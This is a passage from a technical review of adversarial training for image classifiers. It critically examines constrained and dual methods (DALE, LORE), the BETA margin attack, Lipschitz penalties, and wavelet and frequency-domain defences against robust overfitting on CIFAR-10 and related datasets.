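At ν = 0 and c = 10, this gives 1.8 for A, 1.7 for B and 1.9 for C, so training selects B. B meets the limit, so ν stays at zero and the choice is stable. The ordinary Lagrangian fails because it rewards C for going far below the limit, whereas at ν = 0 the quadratic term penalises only A, which exceeds the limit.

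When ordinary Lagrangian updates oscillate, Ramirez and colleagues recommend letting the multiplier respond to the current violation as well as the accumulated one, which they describe as equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method. They tested this on their problem of minimising cos x with a limit on sin x, where no fixed weight gives the right answer and ordinary Lagrangian updates do not converge. With a strong enough response to the current violation, the updates found the solution at all eight limits tested. The theory behind this is local, so it applies only when training starts near a solution.

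### The DALE algorithm

Robey and colleagues' training method, DALE (dual adversarial learning), also changes the attack. They write the robust loss as the smallest number t that is at least as large as the loss at every allowed perturbation of an image. This turns one maximisation into a semi-infinite problem, with infinitely many constraints on finitely many weights. Each perturbation has a dual variable, and for a given image these variables form a probability distribution. The attacker can therefore choose a distribution over perturbations that maximises the average loss, instead of looking for the single worst perturbation.

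If the distribution may not concentrate too much on a few perturbations, the best one has the density

$$\lambda(\delta) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) - \mu}{\gamma}\right),$$

where μ is a cutoff and γ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Perturbations with a loss below μ are never chosen, and the others become more likely as their loss rises. Suppose there are four equally large groups of perturbations, with losses of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3. With μ = 1, the last two groups get probabilities of 20% and 80%, for an average loss of 2.7. DALE simplifies the formula by setting μ to zero, which lowers the average to about 2.1. Sampling exactly from this simpler distribution would understate the worst-case loss of 3 quite badly.

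In practice, DALE's attack stays much closer to PGD. It repeats the step

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\Delta\left(\delta + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_\delta \log \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) + \sqrt{2\eta T}\,\xi\right)\right),$$

where η is the step size, T is a temperature and ξ is random noise. At T = 0 this is a PGD step, because taking the logarithm of a positive loss does not change the signs of its gradient. On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues set the factor in front of the noise to 0.0001, and higher values reduced robustness. They tried values down to a millionth but not zero, so it is unclear whether the noise helps at all.

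The full method works like this:

1. Attack each batch of images with several of these noisy steps.
2. Hold the perturbations fixed, and update the weights to lower the robust loss plus ν times the clean loss.
3. Add η_d times the difference between the average clean loss and ρ to ν, where η_d is a small step size. If the result is negative, set ν to zero.

For example, if the clean loss is 1.3, ρ is 0.8 and the step size is 0.001, the update raises ν by 0.0005. In the run that Robey and colleagues plot, the clean loss started above the limit and ν rose. After several epochs the network met the limit, and ν began to fall, which shifted the emphasis to robustness.

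They argue that the method converges when the loss is convex in the network's weights, as in logistic regression. For deep networks, they rely on the observation that gradient descent usually finds good solutions, and they suggest updating ν more slowly than the weights.

### How much the dual update adds

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 and attacked them with 20 PGD steps. They also ran DALE without the third step, so that ν stayed fixed:

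| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| DALE, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| DALE, ρ = 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, ρ = 1.1 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| DALE, ν fixed at 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| DALE, ν fixed at 0.2 | 86.8% | 49.3% |
| DALE, ν fixed at 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |

DALE with ρ = 0.8 has 4.3 points more clean accuracy than TRADES and slightly more robust accuracy. The table only weakly supports Robey and colleagues' conclusion that DALE's strong results depend on updating ν during training, which they draw because no fixed ν reached 50% robust accuracy. Compared with DALE at ρ = 0.8, fixing ν at 0.1 lowers robust accuracy by 0.6 points but raises clean accuracy by 1.4 points. Fixing ν at 0.2 gives higher clean and robust accuracy than DALE with ρ = 0.5. They tried fixed values of ν from 0.1 to 1.0, and robust accuracy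 was highest at 0.1, so a lower value might have passed 50%.

The comparison with TRADES also suggests that something other than the dual update produces most of the gain. If ν is fixed, DALE's loss is essentially the TRADES loss multiplied by ν, with a penalty weight of 1/ν. The TRADES network in the table used a penalty weight of 6, which corresponds to ν = 0.17. DALE with ν fixed at 0.1 or 0.2 should therefore behave much like TRADES, but its clean accuracy was about six points higher. The attack noise, the overall scale of the loss or other details of the code may explain this. Clean accuracy also fell by almost two points as the fixed weight on the clean loss rose from 0.1 to 1.0, although one would expect a larger weight to improve it.

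The differences in robust accuracy are small, and the paper does not report repeated runs or results under AutoAttack. It also gives two clean accuracies for ρ = 0.8, 85.0% and, in a separate table, 83.8%, with the same robust accuracy. The separate table still supports the claim that DALE can exceed 85% clean and 50% robust accuracy, because it lists 85.3% and 50.3% for ρ = 0.7.

The limit ρ does have a practical advantage over a weight. At each of eleven values between 0.1 and 1.1, a ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50 ended within 1.7 points of each other in clean accuracy, so a limit chosen for one network works for the other. The limit controls robustness less well. Raising ρ permits more networks and rules out none, so the lowest attainable robust loss cannot rise. But when ρ rose from 0.6 to 1.1, the ResNet-50's robust accuracy fell from 52.0% to 49.9%, and its clean accuracy fell too.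 Either training failed to find the better networks, or robustness on the training images did not carry over to new ones.

These runs do not test whether DALE prevents robust overfitting. Robey and colleagues chose their settings by robust accuracy on validation images and report one result per network, not separate results for the best and final checkpoints.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theoretical case for DALE rests on a guarantee for new data. Let P be the lowest robust loss that any network meeting the limit can have on new data, and let D be the optimal value of the dual problem on n training images. With high probability,

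$$|P - D| \le M\alpha + (1 + \bar\nu)\max(\zeta_{\text{rob}}, \zeta_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $\bar\nu$ is the larger of two optimal dual variables, one for the training set and one for the whole distribution. The same theorem states that some network minimising the Lagrangian has a clean loss of at most ρ + $\zeta_{\text{clean}}$ on new data.

The two ζ terms come from assumed bounds. For every network in the class, the robust loss on the training images is assumed to be within $\zeta_{\text{rob}}$ of the robust loss on new data, and the clean loss on the training images within $\zeta_{\text{clean}}$ of the clean loss on new data. Both terms are assumed to shrink as n grows. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that results for the clean loss do not imply the same results for the robust loss, but they cite growing evidence that the robust version holds for deep networks.

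Robust overfitting is a failure of this assumption at the usual training set size. The plain network of Stutz and colleagues fitted most of the attacked training images but ended with a robust test loss of around 4. That fit suggests its robust training loss was below 1, in which case $\zeta_{\text{rob}}$ has to be at least 3. A guarantee with a margin of 3 is useless when good networks have losses between 1 and 2. The usual way to prove such an assumption also looks unlikely to work, because it requires that the networks cannot fit random labels, and Dong, Xu and colleagues found that TRADES can fit them almost perfectly under attack.

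The theory gives a stronger guarantee for the clean loss than for the robust loss, because the clean-loss guarantee depends only on $\zeta_{\text{clean}}$. However, robust overfitting affects the robust loss, not the clean loss.

The assumption covers every network, including one trained with a fixed weight, as in TRADES. If it held, that network's clean and robust losses would both carry over to new data. The constraint sets a chosen level for the clean loss on the training images, but it does not make either loss generalise better.

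The theorem bounds the value of the dual problem but not the robust loss of the network that training returns. At ν = 1.125 in the three-model example, A and C both minimise the Lagrangian. The theorem is satisfied because C meets the limit, but training might return A. C's robust loss is 1.9, which is also well above the dual value of 1.45.

Strict limits weaken the guarantee further, because the error is multiplied by 1 + $\bar\nu$. Robey and colleagues show that the optimal dual variable for the whole distribution is at most 1/ρ times the robust loss of a perfectly accurate classifier. If that robust loss is 10, the bound is 12.5 for ρ = 0.8 and 100 for ρ = 0.1.

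### The general case against fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues make a more practical argument for constraints, which applies far beyond adversarial training. Finding a penalty coefficient that meets a requirement can take many training runs. In one of their examples, where half of a network's weights had to be zero, the search took seven runs, while an earlier constrained method could meet the requirement in one.

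They also trained a small classifier whose average predicted probability for one of two classes had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest weights gave averages between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest gave 75% or more. When they used a dual variable instead, 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid hit the target. Accuracy was 84% at the target and 74% with the closest penalty weight that met the requirement. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty weight between 1 and 2.15.

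Constrained training adds little computation, taking 5.2% longer than penalised training in the classification example and 1.6% longer in the sparsity example. Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a stated limit makes a requirement harder to relax without anyone noticing, since lowering a penalty weight can look like routine tuning.

This case is less compelling for DALE than for a fairness rule or a memory budget, because nobody outside the project requires a clean loss of 0.8. Robey and colleagues tried eleven values of ρ and compared the results, which is about as much work as trying eleven weights. Ramirez and colleagues themselves consider penalties more suitable for quantities that people are willing to trade off, as clean accuracy and robustness often are. Their experiments also do not include adversarial training, where maximising over perturbations adds another source of instability.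 They warn that even in simpler problems, small batches give noisy estimates of a constraint, so the dual variable may fluctuate instead of settling.

### A separate limit for each image

Because DALE limits only the average clean loss, the loss can still differ greatly between images. With ρ = 0.8, it could be 0.1 on half the images and 1.5 on the rest. *LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) instead sets a limit for each image. It deals with image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The best known is CLIP, whose embeddings can be compared with embeddings of text, so it can classify images into categories it wasn't trained on.

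Their starting point is FARE, a method that makes an existing encoder robust without using labels. With φ for the encoder during training and φ₀ for the original one, FARE minimises the largest distance that an attack can create between φ(x + δ) and φ₀(x). At large radii this badly damages the encoder's performance on clean images, especially early in training. LORE keeps the same robust loss and adds the limit

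$$\|\varphi(x) - \varphi_0(x)\|_2^2 \le \rho\,\|\varphi_0(x)\|_2^2 \qquad \text{for almost every image } x.$$

Giving each image its own limit requires a dual variable for each image. Khodabandeh and colleagues train a small second network to supply these variables. It takes an image's original embedding as input and outputs a positive weight, which training raises if the image exceeds its limit. For each batch, the method runs one attack, updates the encoder several times, and then updates the second network once.

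They also prove that, under this limit, an image's similarity to any text, measured by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, can change by at most 2√ρ. For ρ = 0.1, a value they use in one experiment, the bound is 0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is too loose to guarantee that the encoder keeps its classifications. Guaranteeing a change of at most 0.02 would require ρ = 0.0001.

The measured results are better than this bound suggests. A CLIP encoder trained on ImageNet at a radius of 4/255 averaged 50.2% clean accuracy on 13 other datasets with LORE and 44.7% with FARE. Under attack at 4/255, it averaged 22.5% with LORE and 18.2% with FARE. The attack combined the two PGD variants from AutoAttack. With a small DINOv2 encoder trained at 4/255, however, LORE was 8.1 points ahead of FARE on clean images but 1.2 points behind under attack at 2/255.

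LORE is more robust than FARE, even though its constraint can only shrink the set of encoders available to training and so cannot lower the minimum robust loss. Khodabandeh and colleagues suggest that the constraint keeps training away from poor local minima. If so, it helps by improving optimisation, not through any guarantee about new data.

Khodabandeh and colleagues' comparison with a fixed penalty supports their approach more directly. They added the distance between clean embeddings to FARE's loss with various fixed weights, and LORE gave a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. But LORE also gives each image its own weight, while the fixed penalty uses one weight for all images. They found that a single dual variable worked much worse than the second network, so part of the gain must come from treating images differently.

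Training in LORE lasted two epochs on ImageNet, or five on a smaller subset. Robust overfitting usually appears much later than this in networks trained from scratch, so LORE does not show whether constraints prevent robust overfitting.

### Separate objectives for attacker and defender

The strongest claim that a better objective can end robust overfitting comes from *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023), which argues that the attacker in standard adversarial training maximizes the wrong quantity. The argument does not involve clean loss. Training is ultimately meant to reduce the number of misclassified images, but this number changes in jumps as weights and pixels change, so it has no useful gradient. Training therefore uses a smooth substitute (a surrogate loss), usually cross-entropy.

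Minimising cross-entropy makes sense for the defender because, suitably scaled, it is never smaller than the classification error, so lowering it lowers an upper bound on the error. The attacker wants to raise the error, and raising an upper bound does not necessarily do that. Suppose there are ten classes and the first is correct. One perturbation gives the first class a probability of 0.11, the second 0.09 and the others 0.10 each. The network still classifies the input correctly, with a loss of 2.21. Another perturbation gives the first class 0.49 and the second 0.51, which causes a misclassification but a loss of only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the first perturbation, even though only the second causes an error.

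In their alternative, the attacker maximises a margin. With $z_j$ for the logit of class j and y for the correct class, the problem for each wrong class is

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\ z_j(x + \delta) - z_y(x + \delta).$$

The attacker solves this for every wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest result. If that result is positive, the network misclassifies the perturbed image, and if it is negative, no perturbation in the set can cause an error. The margin has a gradient, so the attacker can search for errors directly. The defender still minimises cross-entropy on the attacked image. The two sides now optimise different quantities, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

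Robey, Latorre and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear three-class classifier whose inputs have two coordinates and whose logits are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. At the point (0, −1) the logits are (1, 0, 0), so the classifier correctly picks the first class. The attacker may move the point by at most 0.8. Within that range, the highest cross-entropy loss is 0.97, at (0, −0.2), where the logits are (0.2, 0, 0) and the classifier is still correct. The margin attacker instead moves the point diagonally to about (0.57, −0.43), where the logits are (0.43, −0.57, 0.57). The classifier then wrongly picks the third class, although the loss is lower, at 0.92.

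The attack is called BETA, for best targeted attack. When tested on nine of the most robust published CIFAR-10 models, BETA with 30 steps came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's results and was about five times as fast. AutoAttack's targeted version of PGD was at least as strong in every case with the same number of steps, so BETA adds little to the methods already available for testing networks, and using it in training was the bigger change.

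### Training with BETA

Robey, Latorre and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and compared the best checkpoint with the last. APGD in the table below is AutoAttack's version of PGD:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy, best and last | 40 PGD steps, best and last | 10 BETA steps, best and last | APGD, best and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71%, 83.21% | 45.91%, 39.45% | 43.64%, 40.21% | 44.36%, 42.62% |
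| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64%, 81.42% | 47.76%, 42.92% | 44.31%, 40.97% | 43.34%, 41.33% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02%, 86.67% | 43.94%, 42.56% | 42.62%, 42.61% | 41.44%, 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37%, 85.30% | 45.22%, 45.00% | 44.54%, 44.36% | 44.32%, 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11%, 81.72% | 49.20%, 48.70% | 46.91%, 45.90% | 45.27%, 45.25% |

When a network is trained with ten BETA steps, its robust accuracy falls by only about 0.2 points between the best and last checkpoints under each of the three attacks. The network trained with PGD loses 6.5 points under a 40-step PGD attack. At the best checkpoint, the ten-step BETA network is no more robust to APGD than the PGD network, so the benefit of BETA training is that it doesn't require early stopping.

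The benefit looks smaller under APGD, where the final networks are only 1.5 points apart, but the APGD figure for PGD training is hard to believe. APGD is supposed to be the stronger attack, yet the final PGD-trained network had 42.62% accuracy against it and only 39.45% against 40 steps of ordinary PGD. Under the most damaging attack for each network, final accuracy is 39.45% for PGD training and 44.12% for ten-step BETA training. The comparison did not test any network against the full AutoAttack.

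BETA also takes much more computation than PGD. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong classes, so ten steps for each class take 90 pairs of passes through the network, plus one for the weight update, compared with eleven in total for PGD. With 100 classes, the attack alone would take 990 pairs. Robey, Latorre and colleagues describe a smoothed version that trains on the perturbations for all wrong classes at once, giving more weight to those with larger margins, instead of discarding all but one.

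### Whether the attacker's loss causes the decline

BETA training nearly removes the decline in robust test accuracy, but the explanation offered for this is incomplete. An attacker with the wrong goal would be too weak on both training and test images. This does not explain why robust error falls on the training images while it rises on the test images, as it did when Rice and colleagues used the same attack for training and testing.

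The mismatch between cross-entropy and error has a measurable but modest effect. The best PGD-trained network correctly classified 45.91% of test images after 40 steps of PGD, which maximizes cross-entropy, and 43.64% after ten steps of BETA per class. At least 2.27% of the test images were therefore classified correctly under PGD but not under BETA.

Other remedies remove all or nearly all of the decline without changing the attacker's goal. Adversarial weight perturbation keeps the usual cross-entropy attack, and training on generated images worked with the attack from TRADES, which also maximises a surrogate loss. Using a surrogate loss in the attack is therefore not enough on its own to cause robust overfitting, though it might still contribute when data are scarce.

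BETA changes both the loss that the attacker maximises and the number of attacks per image. Choosing the best of nine attacks makes the training images harder to fit, and several other remedies also seem to work by preventing a close fit. Running nine cross-entropy attacks, one aimed at each wrong class, would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

A problem with only two classes would provide an even cleaner test. The cross-entropy loss is then

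$$\log\left(1 + e^{z_j - z_y}\right),$$

which rises whenever the margin rises, so both attackers want exactly the same perturbation. If the attacker's surrogate causes robust overfitting, a classifier for two classes should not suffer from it, even with ordinary PGD training. Robey, Latorre and colleagues ran all their experiments on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

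## The explanation from unconstrained behaviour between training points

All the losses so far, including BETA's, measure the classifier at training images or within ε of them. A fifth explanation of robust overfitting is that training leaves the classifier unconstrained everywhere else. Late in training, the classifier becomes flatter around the training images, but it can become steeper in the gaps between them, where new images lie. On this view, another loss term won't solve the problem, and the limit on sensitivity should instead be built into the function itself so that it holds for every input.

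This explanation overlaps with the one from too little data, because additional images fill the same gaps between training points. Unlike that one, it predicts that a network trained on only 50,000 images should stay robust to the end of training if it has a suitable built-in limit on its behaviour in those gaps.

### Gradient penalties and spectral normalisation

The gradient penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez acts mainly around the training images. Suppose each input is a single number, the training points are the integers, the target is always 0, and the network computes

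$$f(x) = 10\,\sin^2(\pi x).$$

At every integer, the output and its slope are both zero, so the loss and the penalty are zero. Halfway between two integers the output is 10, and on the way there the slope reaches 31. Adversarial training with a radius of 0.1 would detect some of this, since the output at 0.1 is 0.95, but it would not detect a function that stays flat within 0.1 of each integer and rises only beyond that.

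Spectral normalisation acts on the weights instead of the loss. It divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, the most the matrix can stretch any vector. Neither the normalised layers nor the usual activation functions can increase the L2 distance between two inputs, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 everywhere, which rules out the function above.

The penalty is a soft limit, because training can exceed it wherever doing so lowers the rest of the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. Normalisation is a hard limit, but it also restricts the network in regions where no image will ever occur, which may exclude functions that would have worked well on real images.

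### A Lipschitz penalty at sampled neighbours

A penalty can also constrain a classifier's behaviour some distance into the gaps between training points. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) train a small network that turns each image into an embedding of 16 or 64 numbers. One of their classifiers stores a prototype image for each class and picks the class whose prototype has the closest embedding.

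Suppose a nearest-prototype classifier embeds an image at distance 0.3 from the correct prototype and 0.5 from the nearest wrong one. Moving the embedding by r changes each distance by at most r, so no move shorter than 0.1 can change the answer. If the embedding network has Lipschitz constant L, no perturbation of the image smaller than 0.1/L can change the answer either.

Dividing every embedding by ten divides both L and the distances between embeddings by ten, so a small L helps only if it is small relative to those distances.

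To keep the network close to a chosen L, Khan and colleagues draw one neighbour y for each training image x by adding Gaussian noise, and add this penalty to the classification loss:

$$\lambda \sum_i \max\left(0,\ \|\varphi(x_i) - \varphi(y_i)\|_2^2 - L^2\|x_i - y_i\|_2^2\right).$$

Here φ is the embedding network and λ is a fixed weight. The neighbours change with every batch. The penalty needs only one extra forward pass, so it requires much less computation than PGD.

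They chose L = 0.032 and measured how often the sampled pairs exceeded the limit at the end of training:

| Dataset | Penalty weight λ | Pairs over the limit | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 87% | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 10 | 25% | 98.3% |
| MNIST | 100 | 4% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 40% | 67.0% |
| Imagenette | 1 | 98% | 76.4% |
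| Imagenette | 10 | 55% | 66.5% |
| Imagenette | 100 | 13% | 30.7% |

(Imagenette is a set of 9,469 training photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.)

The main experiments use λ = 10. At this setting, the CIFAR-10 network exceeds the limit almost everywhere, and its embeddings move 2.5 times as far as the limit allows, on average. Setting L to zero gives nearly the same training curves, so the exact limit hardly matters. The penalty mostly pulls each image's embedding towards that of its noisy copy.

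Even a network that met the limit at every sampled pair could be far more sensitive than it appears. Suppose the embedding is a single number w·x. An attacker can change it by ‖w‖ per unit of L2 length, but random noise in 3,072 dimensions changes it by only about ‖w‖/√3072, or 55 times less. Random neighbours would therefore meet a limit of 0.032 on average even if the true Lipschitz constant were 1.8. In the example with prototypes, the protected radius would then be 0.06 instead of 3.1. Goodfellow and colleagues found the same difference between random and worst-case directions when they trained with noise.

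Khan and colleagues acknowledge that sampling gives no guarantee and describe their robustness results as empirical. The best of these results are on MNIST, where the prototype classifier trained with the penalty had about 53% accuracy under PGD at a radius of 0.20. The accuracy of all the networks trained without the penalty had fallen to nearly zero at that radius.

The penalty's benefit is less clear on CIFAR-10. The smallest L2 change an attack found that fooled the prototype classifier averaged 0.194, with or without the penalty. Even without the penalty, the prototype classifier was often more robust than a linear one, so the choice of classifier seems to matter at least as much as the penalty. For linear classifiers on CIFAR-10, Khan and colleagues report in one passage that the penalty clearly helps at small radii and in another that it doesn't help at all.

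Each attack used a single random start, and they did not run AutoAttack. They also warn that in early tests they mistakenly included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attacker maximises. The penalty partly counteracted the attack, which made the networks look much more robust than they were.

The study shows that a sampled penalty can help on easy images. It does not test whether the penalty prevents robustness from declining late in training, because it reports robustness only after training and has no adversarially trained network for comparison.

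### Haar wavelets on a 2×2 block

Another approach is to make the network completely insensitive to some kinds of change. Transform-domain methods rewrite an image, or the output of a layer, as a sum of fixed patterns, then remove or weaken some of those patterns. The Fourier transform uses waves that extend across the whole image, while wavelets are patterns confined to a small area.

The simplest wavelet is the Haar wavelet. For a block of four pixels with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, it gives four new numbers:

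$$LL = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b+c+d), \qquad LH = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b-c-d),$$

$$HL = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b+c-d), \qquad HH = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b-c+d).$$

LL is twice the average brightness. The other three describe the differences between rows, between columns and between diagonals. Together the four numbers contain all the information in the block. A low-pass filter keeps only LL and so halves the image's width and height.

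If an attacker changes each pixel by ε or −ε, the effect on LL depends on the signs:

| Change to top row | Change to bottom row | Change in LL |
|---|---|---|
| +ε, +ε | +ε, +ε | 2ε |
| +ε, +ε | +ε, −ε | ε |
| +ε, −ε | +ε, −ε | 0 |
| +ε, −ε | −ε, +ε | 0 |

Of the 16 possible sign patterns, 6 cancel completely, 8 keep half their effect, and the 2 with equal signs keep all of it. An alternating pattern has no effect on any image, including new ones, so the filter sets a hard limit in some directions but no useful limit in the others.

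An attacker doesn't need to know about the filter to get around it. If the network starts with this filter, its output depends on the four pixels only through their sum, so the gradient is the same for all four and FGSM gives them equal signs. A low-pass filter can stop perturbations made for another network, but it doesn't cancel any part of an attack computed through the filter.

### Adversarial Wavelet Training

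The method of Yan, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training*, combines wavelets with adversarial training instead of replacing it. A Wide ResNet with 34 layers learns from images attacked with PGD at a radius of about 8/255. Near the end of the network, just before the final average pooling, a new layer applies the Haar transform to the features and averages the results:

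$$\tfrac{1}{4}(LL + LH + HL + HH).$$

Yan and colleagues argue that high frequencies matter for robustness, so blending them with the low frequencies is better than discarding them. But with the usual formulas for the four numbers, b, c and d cancel in this sum, which leaves a/2. (Other sign conventions leave one of the other three values.) On paper, then, the layer keeps one value in four and halves it instead of averaging across the block, so it preserves alternating patterns just as well as equal ones. The next layer can undo the halving by doubling its weights.

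The results fit a layer that does very little. The baseline on CIFAR-10 is adversarial training with carefully tuned settings, which Yan and colleagues also used for their own network. On CIFAR-100 they compare only with earlier, less tuned methods. The last column shows accuracy under the targeted version of PGD from AutoAttack:

| Dataset and method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | Targeted PGD |
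|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tuned baseline | 87.25% | 54.45% | 51.55% |
| CIFAR-10, wavelet averaging | 87.34% | 54.76% | 51.77% |
| CIFAR-10, low-pass filter | 86.94% | 54.94% | 51.28% |
| CIFAR-100, standard adversarial training | 59.83% | 29.44% | 25.77% |
| CIFAR-100, wavelet averaging | 61.47% | 32.19% | 28.11% |
| CIFAR-100, low-pass filter | 61.66% | 31.31% | 27.48% |

On CIFAR-10, the gains over the tuned baseline are about the size of the variation between runs. Standard adversarial training reached 50.14% under PGD, 4.6 points below the wavelet network, so the tuned settings account for 4.3 of those points. The same settings may explain much of the gain on CIFAR-100. When Yan and colleagues changed only the wavelet layer on CIFAR-10, including it raised the Wide ResNet's accuracy under PGD by 0.08 points and lowered an ordinary ResNet's by 0.76.

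One of their robustness tests also looks unreliable. Under an attack designed for networks that hide their gradients, accuracy was still 47.19% at a radius of 0.155, five times the training radius. PGD had already reduced accuracy to 54.76% at the training radius, so the other attack was probably weak.

Yan and colleagues present five theorems as support for the claim that their network has a small Lipschitz constant. A typical one concerns a function f for which

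$$|f(x+\delta) - f(x)| \le C|\delta|^{\alpha}.$$

The theorem then bounds the wavelet coefficients of f at scale a by a constant times |a|^(α + 1/2), so smooth functions have small coefficients at fine scales. This is a standard result in wavelet theory, but it applies to any function of one variable that is already smooth. None of the theorems involves the network's weights, and nothing shows that the function the network computes from images has small coefficients. The theorems therefore do not bound the trained network's sensitivity.

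Yan and colleagues also point to smooth loss curves and small gradients during training. Neither shows how the network behaves away from the training images, and Rice and colleagues saw training loss fall smoothly while robust test error rose. The wavelet network was trained with early stopping, so its results do not show whether the layer would have prevented robust overfitting.

### The frequencies of adversarial perturbations

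Filtering would make sense if adversarial perturbations consisted mainly of fine detail. Yan and colleagues start from this premise, citing a 2019 study by Yin and others among other papers. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues, 2021) cites the same study for nearly the opposite conclusion, that perturbations are not only a high-frequency phenomenon. The 2021 paper's experiments suggest that whether perturbations are mainly high-frequency depends on the data.

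They first measured which frequencies ordinary networks use. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, most of the useful information is in the low frequencies, as expected for large printed digits. On CIFAR-10, it is spread over the whole spectrum. They then added noise at one frequency at a time. The SVHN network was sensitive only to low frequencies, while the CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to both low and high frequencies.

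Perturbations computed against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network were spread fairly evenly over the frequency spectrum. When Bernhard and colleagues trained a network on low-pass filtered images, it became less sensitive to high-frequency noise, but the perturbations that fooled it moved to the low frequencies, because the attack exploits whichever frequencies the network uses.

They also tried a frequency constraint in the loss. With x_low for an image after a low-pass filter, x_high for the same image after a high-pass filter, and f for the logits, the loss is

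$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda_1\|f(x) - f(x_{\text{low}})\|_2^2 + \lambda_2\|f(x) - f(x_{\text{high}})\|_2^2.$$

The second term pushes the network to give the same answer when the fine detail is missing, and the third pushes it to do so when the coarse shapes are missing. Setting λ₂ to zero leaves only the low-frequency constraint. Without adversarial training, this constraint gave 41% accuracy under PGD on SVHN at a radius of 0.03, but no robustness on CIFAR-10.

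The SVHN result is remarkable for a method that never runs an attack during training. It is still well below the 61% that Rice and colleagues reached with their best adversarially trained SVHN network, though they used a different network and a slightly larger attack.

Although the method is called a constraint, it consists of two penalties with fixed weights, which training evaluates only at the training images. It therefore constrains behaviour between those images no more than a gradient penalty does. Putting the filter inside the network would constrain that behaviour for the frequencies the filter removes, but the CIFAR-10 results suggest that an attacker could use plenty of others. Bernhard and colleagues also cite earlier work in which attacks restricted to low frequencies defeated adversarially trained ImageNet networks in fewer steps than ordinary attacks needed.

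### Swapping the frequency spectrum

In *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness*, Tan, Kawamoto and Kera (2023) avoid choosing between high and low frequencies. The Fourier transform describes an image as a set of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The phases determine most of what people recognise in an image.

Networks can rely on the phases too. Tan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 images that kept their own phases but received the amplitudes of other images chosen at random. The network classified 92.7% of normal test images correctly, compared with 94.1% after ordinary training. When they instead used the labels of the images that supplied the amplitudes, accuracy was only 51.7%.

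Their method, Adversarial Amplitude Swap, changes the images used in adversarial training:

1. Attack a training image as usual.
2. Split both the clean and the attacked image into amplitudes and phases.
3. Combine the attacked amplitudes with the clean phases. A second new image combines the clean amplitudes with the attacked phases.
4. Train on the new images in place of the attacked one, with the emphasis on the version with clean phases.

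Tan and colleagues report that this prevents both catastrophic and robust overfitting. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, it raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 4.6 points and its accuracy under attack by 6.1 points.

The lack of overfitting may be partly because the swap weakens the attack. For example, an attack might change one wave of the clean image, written as a complex number, from 3 + 4i to 4 + 3i. The amplitude stays at 5, so restoring the clean phase gives 3 + 4i again and removes the change. If the attack instead makes the wave 20% stronger, the whole change survives. The difference between two amplitudes is never larger than the distance between the two complex numbers, so the image with clean phases is never further from the clean image in L2 distance than the attacked image is.

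Robust overfitting is milder when training perturbations are smaller, as Wei and colleagues found for radii up to 8/255. A weaker attack is also consistent with the higher clean accuracy, but does not obviously explain the gain in robustness. However, early stopping alone recovers about as much as this 6.1-point gain in many CIFAR-10 runs, so any assessment of the gain depends heavily on the choice of checkpoint.

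The swap changes the training images but does not limit the function anywhere else. If it does prevent robust overfitting, it is a successful kind of augmentation and not evidence that a built-in limit on the function is necessary.

### Lipschitz bounds by construction

A limit that holds for all directions and all inputs has to come from the network's structure. If one layer can at most double a distance and the next can at most triple it, together they can increase it at most sixfold. A network's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the product of the norms of its weight matrices, as long as the activation functions don't increase distances.

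This bound can be very loose. Suppose the first layer doubles one coordinate and divides the other by ten, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has an L2 norm of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they multiply both coordinates by 0.2. The bound is 20 times too high because each layer shrinks the coordinate that the other doubles.

Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, use such a product with the 1-norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all inputs. For a network with m layers and a target constant of λ, each layer's norm may be at most

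$$\lambda^{1/m}.$$

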